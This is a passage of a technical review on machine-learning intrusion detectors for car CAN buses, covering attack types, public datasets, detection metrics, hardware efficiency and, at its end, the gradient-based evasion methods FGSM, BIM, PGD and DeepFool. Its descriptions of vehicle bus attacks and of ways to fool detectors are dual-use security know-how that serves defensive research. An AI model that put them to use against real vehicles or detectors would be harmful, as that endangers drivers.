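# Adversarial robustness and computational efficiency in machine-learning intrusion detectors for vehicles

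## What does a learned intrusion detector in a vehicle do?

An intrusion detection system in a vehicle monitors messages between the vehicle's computers and raises an alarm when a message looks malicious. Some systems apply hand-written rules, such as a rule that messages of a certain kind always have the same length. A learned detector instead uses a machine-learning model trained on recordings to recognize normal or malicious traffic. Below, "detector" means a learned detector unless stated otherwise.

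Such a detector must meet two requirements that may conflict. It has to detect malicious messages that an attacker has altered to look normal to the model, and it has to run quickly on a small computer with little memory and energy to spare.

### Control units and the CAN bus

The engine, brakes, steering, doors and airbags of a modern car all depend on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one or a few functions. Lampe and Meng (2023) report in *can-train-and-test* that an ordinary passenger car has more than 80 ECUs. Most cars link these units through the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires with a protocol that Bosch developed in the 1980s.

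ECUs send data over CAN in short packets called frames. The important parts of a frame for intrusion detection are its identifier (11 bits in the standard format), a length code that gives the number of data bytes, and the data field, or payload, which holds up to eight bytes. The identifier marks the kind of message and sets its priority. If two ECUs start sending at the same moment, the frame with the lower identifier goes first. Every ECU on the bus receives every frame and ignores those it doesn't need.

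Detection is possible because normal traffic is very regular. Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, give the example of a powertrain unit that broadcasts engine speed, vehicle speed and odometer reading under a single identifier every 0.05 seconds. Each of these values is called a signal. Manufacturers keep the layout of signals within the payload secret and vary it between models, so researchers often have to treat the payload as a plain string of bits. *GIDS* (2019), which describes an early deep-learning detector, reports a total volume of about 1,954 messages a second.

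CAN has neither authentication nor encryption. A receiving unit cannot verify who sent a frame, and any device on the bus can read all the traffic and transmit under any identifier. Each frame's checksum detects transmission errors but not forgeries, because an attacker can compute a matching checksum. An attacker may reach the bus through the diagnostic port near the driver's seat or through a unit with a wireless connection. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of an unaltered Jeep Cherokee. Their demonstration led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles and drew many researchers to the problem.

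Adding cryptography to CAN would require manufacturers to re-engineer existing networks. Lampe and Meng see lower cost as the appeal of intrusion detection, since a manufacturer, and in some cases an owner, can add a detector to a vehicle already on the road.

### Attacks on the bus

Attacks are usually classified by what happens to the frames. In an injection attack, also called fabrication, the attacker adds frames while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. The crudest versions flood the bus, either with top-priority frames that keep other units from sending (denial of service) or with random frames (fuzzing). A targeted injection forges a specific message, such as the engine speed. Receiving units then get contradictory information, and the added frames disrupt the normal timing of the traffic.

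A suspension attack silences a unit, so its frames disappear from the bus. In a masquerade attack, the attacker also transmits forged frames in the silenced unit's place at the normal rate, so they neither contradict genuine frames nor disturb the timing. Verma and colleagues explain that Miller and Valasek needed a masquerade for the Jeep because, when its braking system received contradictory messages, it switched off the collision-prevention function they wanted to exploit.

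Replay means resending genuine frames at a later time. The term describes where the content comes from, so a replay can be an injection or a masquerade. Replay is hard to detect because each payload is valid on its own and wrong only for the moment when it appears.

### What detectors read and how they learn

Detectors differ first in their input. Flow-based detectors use the timing, frequency or order of identifiers and ignore the payload. They need little computation and are well suited to detecting attacks that add frames. Payload-based detectors examine the data bytes, sometimes after decoding them into signals. This takes more computation but may catch masquerade attacks. Hybrid detectors use both.

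Suspension attacks have proved difficult to detect, although the missing frames should in principle also show up in message timing. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested three detectors that work on raw frames against seven families of attack. They measured performance by F1-score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector that did best on denial of service, a model that draws a boundary around normal message statistics, scored 94.2% on that attack but only 6.2% on suspension and 2.7% on replay. None of the three exceeded 13.5% on suspension.

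The second difference is how the model learns. A supervised classifier learns from messages labelled normal or malicious. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five such classifiers, four built from decision trees and one neural network. Each takes the eight payload bytes of a single frame as eight numbers and classifies that frame alone. Supervised learning requires recorded attacks, and a classifier may not recognise an attack unlike those in its training data.

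Unsupervised detectors avoid that requirement by learning only what normal traffic looks like. Two designs dominate the deep-learning work. An autoencoder compresses its input to a smaller representation and tries to reconstruct the original from it. A predictor takes the most recent messages and forecasts the next one. After training on normal traffic, both should make larger errors on unusual traffic than on normal traffic. The anomaly score is the difference between the reconstruction or forecast and the actual message, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *GIDS* instead trains one of its two networks on normal traffic and random fake data, to catch attacks that nobody has recorded.

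Detection depends a good deal on how much traffic the model sees at once. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compared six payload-based detectors on the same attacks. A small autoencoder that reads one message at a time found 92% of randomised payloads but none of the injected replays, as expected of a model with no memory of earlier messages. A predictor with a window of 39 earlier messages found up to 69% of the injected replays. No detector found more than 36% of the replays by masquerade.

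Developers usually set the threshold using the detector's scores on held-out attack-free traffic. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Koltai and colleagues varied the threshold for CANet, an autoencoder with a separate memory for each identifier, on traffic from a real car. In one configuration, raising it cut the share of normal traffic that set off an alarm from 2.3% to 1.5%, but also cut the share of attacks detected from 16.9% to 11.7%. No threshold would have made this a good detector on that car.

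A detector on any ECU receives all the traffic on that ECU's bus, because CAN is a broadcast medium. Many vehicles have several buses connected by a gateway, and a detector on the gateway can monitor more than one. V2X messages are the wireless messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with their surroundings. Suitable places for detectors of these messages are the on-board unit, which handles the vehicle's radio links, and roadside units, which are fixed stations along the road. The term "edge device" covers all of these computers. They differ widely in computing power, and a design that fits a roadside unit may be far too demanding for an ECU.

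### Measuring detection

A detector can miss an attack by judging a malicious message normal (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by judging a normal message malicious (a false positive). Recall is the share of malicious messages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious, and the F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

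Even a very low false-positive rate can be intolerable in a car. At about 2,000 messages a second, a detector that classifies each message separately with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about two false alarms every second, or 7,000 an hour. Lampe and Meng point out that drivers who are used to false alarms may ignore a real one or disable the system.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides most of this because malicious messages are rare. In the recordings that Hossain and Moriano used, 49,663 of about 1.55 million frames were malicious, or 3.2%. A program that labelled every frame normal would be 96.8% accurate but detect no attacks. The table compares this program with two of their trained models, using rates calculated from the error counts on their test data.

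| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every frame normal | 96.8% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Neural network | 99.1% | 74.6% | 0.09% | 0.845 |
| Decision tree | 99.4% | 88.8% | 0.21% | 0.908 |

By accuracy the two models are nearly equal, yet the neural network missed 3,781 attack frames and the decision tree 1,668. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four possible outcomes into account:

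MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of malicious and normal messages classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed attacks. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to +1 for perfect detection, and 0 means no better than chance. If a detector never raises an alarm, the formula divides zero by zero, and the coefficient is set to 0 by convention.

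This problem occurs in published results. In the hardest test that Lampe and Meng report, where both the vehicle and the attacks were absent from training, the tree-based model Extra Trees has an accuracy of 99.88% and a recall of zero. The top-ranked model in that test, the clustering method BIRCH, has an F1-score of 0.9984. However, its reported recall equals its accuracy, which happens when recall is averaged over normal and malicious messages in proportion to their numbers. Its scores are also what we would expect if it labelled every message normal. A high F1-score is therefore informative only if it is calculated for the malicious class.

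Some detectors classify a whole window of traffic at once, rather than each message. Evaluators commonly count a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious message. Koltai and colleagues warn that this can make a detector appear better than it would on single messages.

### The in-vehicle datasets

Few researchers have a car they can safely attack, so most work depends on a handful of public recordings, four of which come up repeatedly.

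**Car-Hacking** was recorded from a Hyundai Sonata and is probably the most widely used dataset. Its attacks are denial of service, fuzzing, and forged gear and engine-speed messages, all injected at high frequency. Verma and colleagues decoded the signals and found that the car was being driven in the normal recordings but not during the attacks, so a model can score well by recognising a stationary car. The attacks are also easy to detect. All six detectors that Longari and colleagues tested found every forged gear and engine-speed message before any attempt at evasion.

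**ROAD**, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, contains about three hours of normal traffic and 33 attack recordings from one undisclosed vehicle. The researchers attacked the vehicle while it ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place, and checked the physical effect of each attack. ROAD's targeted injections are much stealthier than those in Car-Hacking, with only one forged frame for each genuine one. The masquerade recordings are partly artificial because the researchers deleted the genuine frames afterwards.

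**ReCAN** (Zago, Longari and colleagues, 2020) contains about 36 million frames from two cars and three trucks, recorded mainly to help others work out the secret signal layouts. It includes no attacks, so anyone who uses it to test a detector has to add synthetic ones. These can be subtler than anything a researcher would risk trying in a moving car, but nobody has observed their effect on a real vehicle.

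**can-train-and-test** covers three Chevrolet models and a Subaru, with nine types of attack, many of them carried out on the road. It is distinctive in having separate test sets that combine known or unknown vehicles with known or unknown attacks, so a study can measure how well a detector works on vehicles and attacks that were not in its training data.

A detector's score can depend heavily on the dataset. One detector compared by Koltai and colleagues learns which vehicle states normally occur together. It had an MCC of 0.98 on Car-Hacking and 0.27 on ROAD. On two cars with identical attacks, the same method had F1-scores of 30% and 89%. Koltai and colleagues deliberately did little tuning for each dataset, and more tuning might have narrowed such gaps. Even so, a near-perfect score on Car-Hacking alone is weak evidence that a detector would work in another vehicle.

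### Robustness and efficiency

From here on, robustness means how well detection holds up against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model misjudge them. Writers on intrusion detection sometimes use the word more broadly, for good performance across vehicles and datasets. Measuring robustness requires specifying what the attacker knows about the model and a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Robust performance is the detector's performance under those conditions, and clean performance is its performance on inputs that nobody has altered to fool the model. Efficiency refers to the time, memory and energy the detector needs to reach its verdicts on a particular edge device.

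## How much time, memory and energy can a detector use?

A detector that reads every frame has to finish with one frame, on average, before the next one arrives. Otherwise, frames queue up and each verdict comes later than the last. The time limit therefore depends on the speed of the bus, while the chip limits memory and energy.

### The time available for one frame

A standard CAN frame with eight data bytes takes 111 bits: 64 for the payload, 11 for the identifier and 36 for the length code, the checksum, control bits and the compulsory gap before the next frame. A bus running at 500 kbit/s can therefore carry about 4,500 such frames a second, or one every 0.22 ms. Bit stuffing lowers this rate, because the sender inserts an opposite bit after five equal bits in a row to keep the receivers synchronised. In the worst case this adds 24 bits to the frame, which lowers the maximum to about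 3,700 frames a second. These rates double at 1 Mbit/s, the top speed of standard CAN.

*Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) gives 2,000 frames a second as an example of the rate a detector must handle, which leaves 0.5 ms per frame. The rate is close to the 1,954 messages a second in *GIDS*. But 2,000 is an average, and normal traffic leaves part of the bus idle. A flooding attack fills the bus, so a detector that can only just handle 2,000 frames a second will fall behind during one.

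A detector that keeps up with the traffic can still give its verdicts late. Many detectors collect a window of frames and process them together, and their designers often divide the processing time by the number of frames. One recurrent network in Khandelwal and Shreejith's comparison took 890 ms to process 5,000 frames on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer with a graphics processor. That is 0.18 ms per frame, well under the 0.5 ms between frames when 2,000 arrive each second. But at that rate the 5,000 frames take 2.5 seconds to arrive, so the verdict on the first frame comes more than three seconds after that frame arrives.

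### Memory and clock speed on automotive chips

An ordinary ECU is built around a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, working memory (RAM) and permanent storage (flash). In *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers*, Crocioni, Gruosso and colleagues (2021) ran one detector on three automotive microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics. The detector is a small autoencoder with 6,272 weights that reads 24 consecutive messages at a time.

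| Microcontroller | Clock | Flash | RAM | Time per 24-message window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC584B | 120 MHz | 2 MB | 192 kB | 11 ms |
| SPC58EC | 180 MHz | 4 MB | 512 kB | 8 ms |
| SPC58NH | 200 MHz | 10 MB | 1,024 kB | 6 ms |

(The paper prints the RAM figures with the unit "Mb", evidently a slip for kilobytes.)

Memory was not a problem, as the detector took only 25 kB of flash, about what 6,272 weights need at four bytes each, and 4 kB of RAM. Processor time is much tighter. At 2,000 frames a second, 24 messages arrive in 12 ms, so intrusion detection would take up 11 of every 12 ms on the slowest chip and half the time on the fastest. These chips also have to control an engine or a gearbox. If the detector had to produce a new result after every message, using overlapping windows, none of the three chips could keep up. The detector was also not especially accurate, with an average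 precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.81 on synthetic traffic.

Larger models don't fit on any chip in the table. *CAN-BERT do it?* (2022) describes a detector that applies the architecture of a language model to sequences of identifiers. The detector has about three million parameters and takes 20 to 70 MB, at least twice the flash of the largest chip.

Newer chips will relax these limits, but not for cars already on the road. *Automotive microcontroller with AI acceleration* (Fischer, 2026) describes the Stellar P3E, which has four 500 MHz cores and a built-in accelerator for neural networks. STMicroelectronics calls it the first automotive microcontroller with such an accelerator and planned to start production in the fourth quarter of 2026. The company says the accelerator is up to 30 times as efficient as a conventional microcontroller core.

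Several researchers use a Raspberry Pi as a stand-in for a vehicle's computer. The Pi 4B has four 1.8 GHz cores and up to 8 GB of RAM, roughly 8,000 times as much as the largest microcontroller above.

### Four ways to shrink a model

Developers can start with a small network, or train a larger one and compress it. There are four common compression methods, which can be combined.

**Quantisation** stores each number with fewer bits. Weights are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers, so 100,000 of them take 400 kB. At 8 bits they take 100 kB and at 4 bits 50 kB. The developer first finds the range of the weights in a layer and divides it into equal steps of width *s*. The software then replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*:

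q = round(w / s), which stands for the value s × q

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, *q* can run from −127 to 127 and the steps between weights are about 0.008 wide. With 4 bits, it runs from −7 to 7 and the steps are about 0.14 wide. The rounding error is at most half a step. Developers usually also quantise the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. The chip can then multiply and add whole numbers and apply the scale factors afterwards.

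The simplest procedure is to round the weights after training, but coarse steps may reduce accuracy. In quantisation-aware training, the software also rounds the weights during training so that the network can adapt to the errors. Training works by following slopes, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to calculate the network's outputs with rounded weights but ignore the rounding when calculating how to correct the weights.

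Careful quantisation can reduce clean performance only slightly. *Models on the Move* (2024) reports 98.98% accuracy for a detector before quantisation and 98.81% afterwards. Khandelwal and Shreejith found that quantisation changed an autoencoder's reconstruction errors, so they had to raise the alarm threshold from 68 to 73 for one car and from 49 to 52 for another. Even with the new threshold, recall for one type of attack on the first car fell from 96.8% to 94.2%. Keeping the old threshold after compressing an anomaly detector would change its balance of false alarms and missed attacks.

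Storing a model's weights in fewer bits does not necessarily make it run much faster. In *LUFT-CAN*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantised the convolutional layers of their detector to 8 bits. Run time fell by 14% on a desktop computer with a graphics processor and by only 6% on a Raspberry Pi. General-purpose processors have fixed-width arithmetic units, and quantising these layers does not speed up the rest of the program.

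**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little. The developer ranks the weights, often by absolute size, deletes the lowest-ranked, trains the remaining network a little longer and repeats the process until accuracy starts to fall. Deleting individual weights leaves gaps in the matrix, so the program must store the position of each remaining weight. If half of 100,000 four-byte weights remain and each position takes two bytes, the total is 300 kB rather than 200 kB. Deleting whole neurons or filters avoids this extra storage because it leaves a smaller matrix without gaps, which any processor can handle.

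Khandelwal and Shreejith used filter pruning to halve the number of filters in each main layer of their earlier autoencoder. Active power fell from 4.89 to 3.11 W, with almost no change in processing time. They also moved the model to a smaller accelerator, so the drop in power can't be attributed to pruning alone.

**Projection** works because the inputs to a layer tend to vary together. The developer runs sample data through the network, finds the few directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, and ignores the others. This replaces one large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A layer with 500 inputs and 200 outputs has 100,000 weights. If 50 directions are enough, the two new matrices have 500 × 50 and 50 × 200 weights, or 35,000 in all, which take up 140 kB at 32 bits per weight and 35 kB at 8 bits. For this layer, projection saves memory only with fewer than 143 directions.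 Further training then recovers some of the accuracy lost in projection.

**Knowledge distillation** trains a new, small network to imitate a large one. The developer first trains the large network, called the teacher, and records its outputs for each training example. These outputs contain more information than the labels. For example, a label marks a frame only as a forged engine speed, whereas the teacher may give that class a probability of 0.90 and fuzzing 0.09, which shows that the two attacks look alike. The developer then trains the small network, called the student, to match both the labels and the teacher's probabilities, and installs only the student in the vehicle. The student may still be too large. Xin and colleagues mention a distilled detector that they consider too computationally demanding for real cars.

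### Low-precision arithmetic on programmable chips

Quantisation saves much more on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, than on an ordinary processor. An FPGA contains many thousands of small lookup tables that can act as simple logic circuits, along with memory blocks and configurable wiring. An ordinary processor usually handles a 4-bit number in an arithmetic unit built for 8 or 32 bits, whereas an FPGA designer can build a multiplier that is only 4 bits wide. The size of a simple multiplier grows roughly with the product of its two input widths, so a 4-bit multiplier takes about a quarter of the logic of an 8-bit one. The designer can use the saved space for more multipliers that work at the same time.

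The extreme case is a binarised network, in which every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. If the bit 1 stands for +1 and the bit 0 for −1, the product of two values is +1 exactly when their bits match. A logic operation called XNOR tests this for many pairs at once. The chip can then add up *n* products without a multiplier by counting the matches and calculating 2 × matches − *n*.

Activations can use more of an FPGA's resources than weights. The tools that Khandelwal and Shreejith used for their recurrent network produce a circuit that compares each activation with a series of thresholds, and the logic this requires grows exponentially with the number of bits in the activation. They therefore fixed the weights at 8 bits and tried activations from 2 to 8 bits. Six bits gave the lowest error on validation data, and the 2-bit version overfitted.

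*Deep Learning-based Embedded Intrusion Detection System for Automotive CAN* (2024) compares the same convolutional detector on a graphics processor and an FPGA. The FPGA took about half as long per message and used less than 6% of the graphics processor's power, with an average accuracy of 99.32%.

### A detector inside the CAN controller

Most detectors start only after the CAN controller, the circuit that connects an ECU to the bus, has received a whole frame and passed it to the processor. *SecCAN* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2025) puts the detector inside the controller. The detector is a small 4-bit network with layers of 64, 32 and 1 neurons, and its input is the identifier and payload of the current frame and of earlier ones. It starts as soon as the last data byte arrives and finishes while the controller is receiving the checksum and closing bits. The controller then attaches the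 result to the message, so the ECU receives both together.

At 1 Mbit/s, the detector has 37.4 µs for this, whatever the length of the payload. On a ZCU104, an FPGA development board, it took 36.5 µs, which left a margin of 0.9 µs. At 500 kbit/s, the available time would double. The extended controller used 73.7 µJ per message, and an 8-bit variant on a Jetson Xavier used about 34 times as much.

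SecCAN's drawback is the chip area it needs. The plain CAN controller uses 887 lookup tables and SecCAN uses 68,888, almost 78 times as many. Khandelwal and Shreejith describe the overhead as less than 30%, measured as a share of all the lookup tables on the FPGA. The network is so large because nearly all its operations have their own circuits and run in parallel. A 2-bit network that the same researchers describe in *Exploring Highly Quantised Neural Networks for Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It needs only 3,999 lookup tables, but takes 0.11 ms and 0.23 mJ per frame. These figures don't show what a manufacturer would pay to build such a circuit into a mass-produced controller.

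SecCAN made few errors on clean data, with 11 in 150,000 messages from Car-Hacking and 25 in 75,000 from a second dataset, Survival Analysis. But all the attacks were injections, and the Car-Hacking test used only the two crudest kinds, denial of service and fuzzing.

### Two detectors on one chip

*Deep Defence on Wheels* combines a supervised classifier with an unsupervised autoencoder on the same model of board. The classifier is a recurrent network with about 6,200 parameters. It reads the identifier and payload of a single frame in two halves and keeps no memory of earlier frames. The autoencoder has 47,425 parameters and reads the identifiers of 100 consecutive frames. Both run at the same time on separate parts of the FPGA, and the system raises an alarm if either detects an attack. The two detectors and the CAN controller together occupy 35% of the lookup tables.

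The classifier takes 0.25 ms per frame, including operating-system delays on the board, so it can process at most 4,000 frames a second. This exceeds the target of 2,000 but falls short of the 4,500 unstuffed frames a second that a full 500 kbit/s bus carries. The autoencoder processes 100 frames in 0.42 ms but must first wait for them to arrive. Khandelwal and Shreejith put this wait at 1 ms on a bus carrying 10,000 messages a second, but it is 10 ms at that rate and 50 ms at 2,000 messages a second.

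On Car-Hacking, the classifier made 11 errors in about 620,000 frames. Seven were false alarms, a rate of 0.0014%, which would still produce about 100 false alarms an hour at 2,000 frames a second. The autoencoder was less reliable. It raised false alarms on 27 of 1,504 normal blocks recorded from a Chevrolet Spark, which would be about one every three seconds at the same traffic rate, but on none of 1,785 from a Hyundai Sonata. A new attack that alters only the payload may escape both detectors, because the autoencoder reads only identifiers and the classifier was trained on known attacks.

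Energy per verdict, the usual figure in this literature, leaves out most of the power a detector draws at low traffic rates. The classifier uses 0.8 mJ per frame, which at 2,000 frames a second is 1.6 W. The autoencoder uses 1.1 mJ per block, which at 20 blocks a second is only 0.02 W. But Khandelwal and Shreejith also report that the autoencoder's implementation draws 2.61 W when idle and 3.11 W when active. A detector in a car has to stay on whenever the bus is in use, so most of the power the battery supplies to it is idle power.

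### A detector on a car's own computer

Unlike most researchers, Xin and colleagues installed their detector, LUFT-CAN, in a car, running it on the Qualcomm 8295 chip of a 2024 LeapMotor C10. LUFT-CAN is an autoencoder that processes 100 frames at a time and looks for repeating patterns in the order and timing of their identifiers.

With the processor fully occupied, the detector took 14.27 seconds to process 100,000 frames, or 0.14 ms per frame. In normal operation it used 6.42% of the processor on average, which at that speed corresponds to only about 450 frames a second. At 2,000 frames a second it would need almost 30%. The test system drew 41.6 W with the detector running and 38.2 W on standby. On a Raspberry Pi, the compressed version took 0.59 ms per frame, which is too slow for 2,000 frames a second.

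Results on recordings from modern cars are also worse than the usual ones. The false-positive rate was 6.0% to 7.4% on the LeapMotor and 4.6% to 10.2% on a Tesla Model 3. Xin and colleagues retrained four earlier detectors on the same recordings, and all four did worse on every attack, although they had scored well on Car-Hacking. The Tesla uses 270 different identifiers, while the car in Car-Hacking uses 37, so a model just large enough for the older car may be too small for a new one.

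### Binarised networks, trees and rules

Some studies measured very low processing times on computers that are not used in cars. In *Towards Ultra-Low Latency*, Dong and Kotenko (2025) tested a binarised network that turns the identifier, the time since the last frame with that identifier, and the payload into 73 bits. They report 0.0061 ms per message, but they measured this on an unnamed processor, not a vehicle device.

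The binarised network's size suggests that Dong and Kotenko didn't measure true one-bit arithmetic. Three layers of 128 neurons on 73 inputs have about 42,000 weights, which would take 5 kB at one bit each and 169 kB at 32 bits. The reported size is 156 kB, so the file probably holds 32-bit numbers. The unbinarised network in the same comparison has half as many neurons per layer and takes 40 kB. Dong and Kotenko acknowledge that some ECUs cannot perform bit-level operations efficiently.

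The more useful finding is that adding the message identifier and timing to the input nearly eliminated false alarms. With the payload alone, the network raised 6,734 false alarms on about 3.8 million normal messages from the Car-Hacking dataset. The addition took only nine more input bits and reduced that number to nine. A larger model could not plausibly have improved this detector as much. On a second, harder dataset, the detector's accuracy was 92.97%.

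Decision trees also save time, because they need hardly any arithmetic. A tree compares one input value with a threshold, takes a branch, and repeats until it reaches a verdict, so a tree ten levels deep needs at most ten comparisons. In *Lightweight Machine Learning Intrusion Detection for IoT/IIoT Networks*, Kuznetsov and Arnesano (2026) measured 5.6 µs per verdict for a decision tree on an ESP32-C3, a cheap microcontroller. They used general network traffic rather than CAN traffic, but the time limit on a CAN bus is about 40 times longer than that even at full load, which should allow a much larger tree or a group of trees.

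Combining many trees usually improves accuracy but takes longer. *Tree-based Intelligent Intrusion Detection System in Internet of Vehicles* (2019) saves time by using only the identifier and three of the eight payload bytes as input, and accuracy on CAN data remains high. According to the comparison in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, a later hybrid system, MTH-IDS, takes 0.57 ms per frame on a Raspberry Pi 3, which is slightly over the 0.5 ms target.

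A system without machine learning is a good baseline for all of these detectors. *Lightweight Multi-Method Intrusion Detection for Automotive CAN Bus Networks* (Galtieri, 2026) describes one that combines three simple checks. One counts how many payload bits have changed since the last frame with the same identifier, another checks the interval between frames, and a timer raises an alarm if an expected frame does not arrive. On recordings from a 2017 Hyundai Sonata with 2,000 to 2,500 messages a second, the system found 90.97% of malicious messages with a false-positive rate of 0.0438%. It found every suspension attack, a type that the learned detectors in Koltai and colleagues' tests failed to detect, but only 81.6% of replayed messages.

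The checks took 229 µs per message on average and needed less than 6 kB of RAM. Galtieri obtained these figures in a simulator of an STM32 microcontroller. A learned detector that uses more time and memory should offer some advantage, such as better detection of replays.

The table collects the learned designs with the fullest measurements.

| Design | Measured on | Time | Energy or power | Clean performance |
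|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCAN (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | ZCU104 FPGA board | 0.0365 ms per frame | 0.074 mJ per frame | 99.97–99.99% accuracy |
| Classifier in *Deep Defence on Wheels* | ZCU104 FPGA board | 0.25 ms per frame | 0.8 mJ per frame | 99.998% accuracy on Car-Hacking |
| Autoencoder in *Deep Defence on Wheels* | ZCU104 FPGA board | 0.42 ms per 100 frames | 1.1 mJ per 100 frames | 94–100% recall |
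| LUFT-CAN (Xin and colleagues) | Computer in a LeapMotor C10 | 14.3 ms per 100 frames | 3.4 W above standby | 92–96% recall on that car |
| Small autoencoder (Crocioni and colleagues) | Three automotive microcontrollers | 6–11 ms per 24 messages | Not reported | 81% recall, 86% precision |
| Binarised network (Dong and Kotenko) | Unnamed processor | 0.0061 ms per message | Not reported | 93% and almost 100% accuracy |

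Only the LeapMotor and the three microcontrollers are the kind of hardware that manufacturers put into cars. None of these researchers measured a detector on a V2X on-board unit or a roadside unit.

They also did not test adversarial examples. Dong and Kotenko list robustness among the advantages of binarised networks, but no experiment in their paper supports this. *CANalyze-AI* (2026) is an exception among efficient designs because it was tested under evasion. It uses two tree-based models to find suspicious windows of 50 frames and a compressed language model to explain them. It needs up to 4 GB of RAM, far more than any microcontroller described above has. Its detection rate fell by 7.1% under evasion, compared with at least 12% for simpler models, but the abstract doesn't specify what the attacker knew or how much they could change.

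## How can an attacker fool a learned detector?

In an evasion attack, the attacker sends adversarial examples to a trained detector without changing the model. Most methods come from image recognition, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter a model's classification. The same mathematics applies to a CAN bus, but an attacker there has fewer changes to choose from.

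### Why small changes can alter a verdict

A trained detector classifies every possible input as normal or malicious, and the decision boundary is the surface between the two classes. Training data fixes the position of this boundary in relatively few places. An eight-byte payload has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion, while Hossain and Moriano trained their classifiers on about 1.1 million frames. Away from the training examples, the boundary may pass very close to inputs that the model classifies correctly.

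In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such weak points near every image they tried. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they changed the pixels by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network misclassified every digit. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read. But the network still classified about half of them correctly, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

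In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how small changes to many inputs can fool a model. Suppose an attacker can change each of *n* inputs by at most ε. To raise the total as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. This raises the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For an image with 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the increase is 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.03. Neural networks aren't linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

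That explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more often along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, which contradicts the assumption of local linearity. The explanation should also be weaker for a detector that reads only the eight bytes of one frame, because there are few small effects to add up. Decision trees are vulnerable for a different reason. Their outputs change abruptly at fixed thresholds, so a slight increase in a value just below a threshold is enough to send the input down another branch.

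### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as a search for the smallest change that alters the verdict. In general form:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x) and x′ ∈ D

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the altered input, d is the distance between them, F is the model's classification, and D is the set of allowed inputs. For images, D contains every image whose pixel values are in the valid range.

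Researchers usually measure distance in one of two ways. The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single input. The Euclidean norm, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes four inputs by 0.1 each, the maximum norm is 0.1 and the Euclidean norm is 0.2.

The other version of the problem sets a perturbation budget ε and asks how badly the model can go wrong within it:

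maximise L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ D

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label *y*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it.

Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for a typical neural network, so the standard attacks approximate a solution. If one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The detection rate measured under attack is therefore an optimistic estimate of the rate against the best attacker with the same knowledge and budget.

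### The standard attacks

The best-known attacks all use the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. This is quick to calculate, but the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point and may be misleading further away.

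The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the slope after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The clip function pulls back any value that has moved outside the budget or the valid range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same idea but usually starts from a random point within the budget, so repeated runs can explore different routes:

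xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π projects a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With a maximum-norm budget, this is the same as clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and reached very similar losses every time. They conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Many later studies use PGD as their strongest test.

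DeepFool looks for a small change instead of using up a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed it to measure how close inputs lie to the boundary. For a model with two verdicts, let g(x) be a score that equals zero on the boundary:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − g(xₜ) × ∇g(xₜ) / ‖∇g(xₜ)‖₂²

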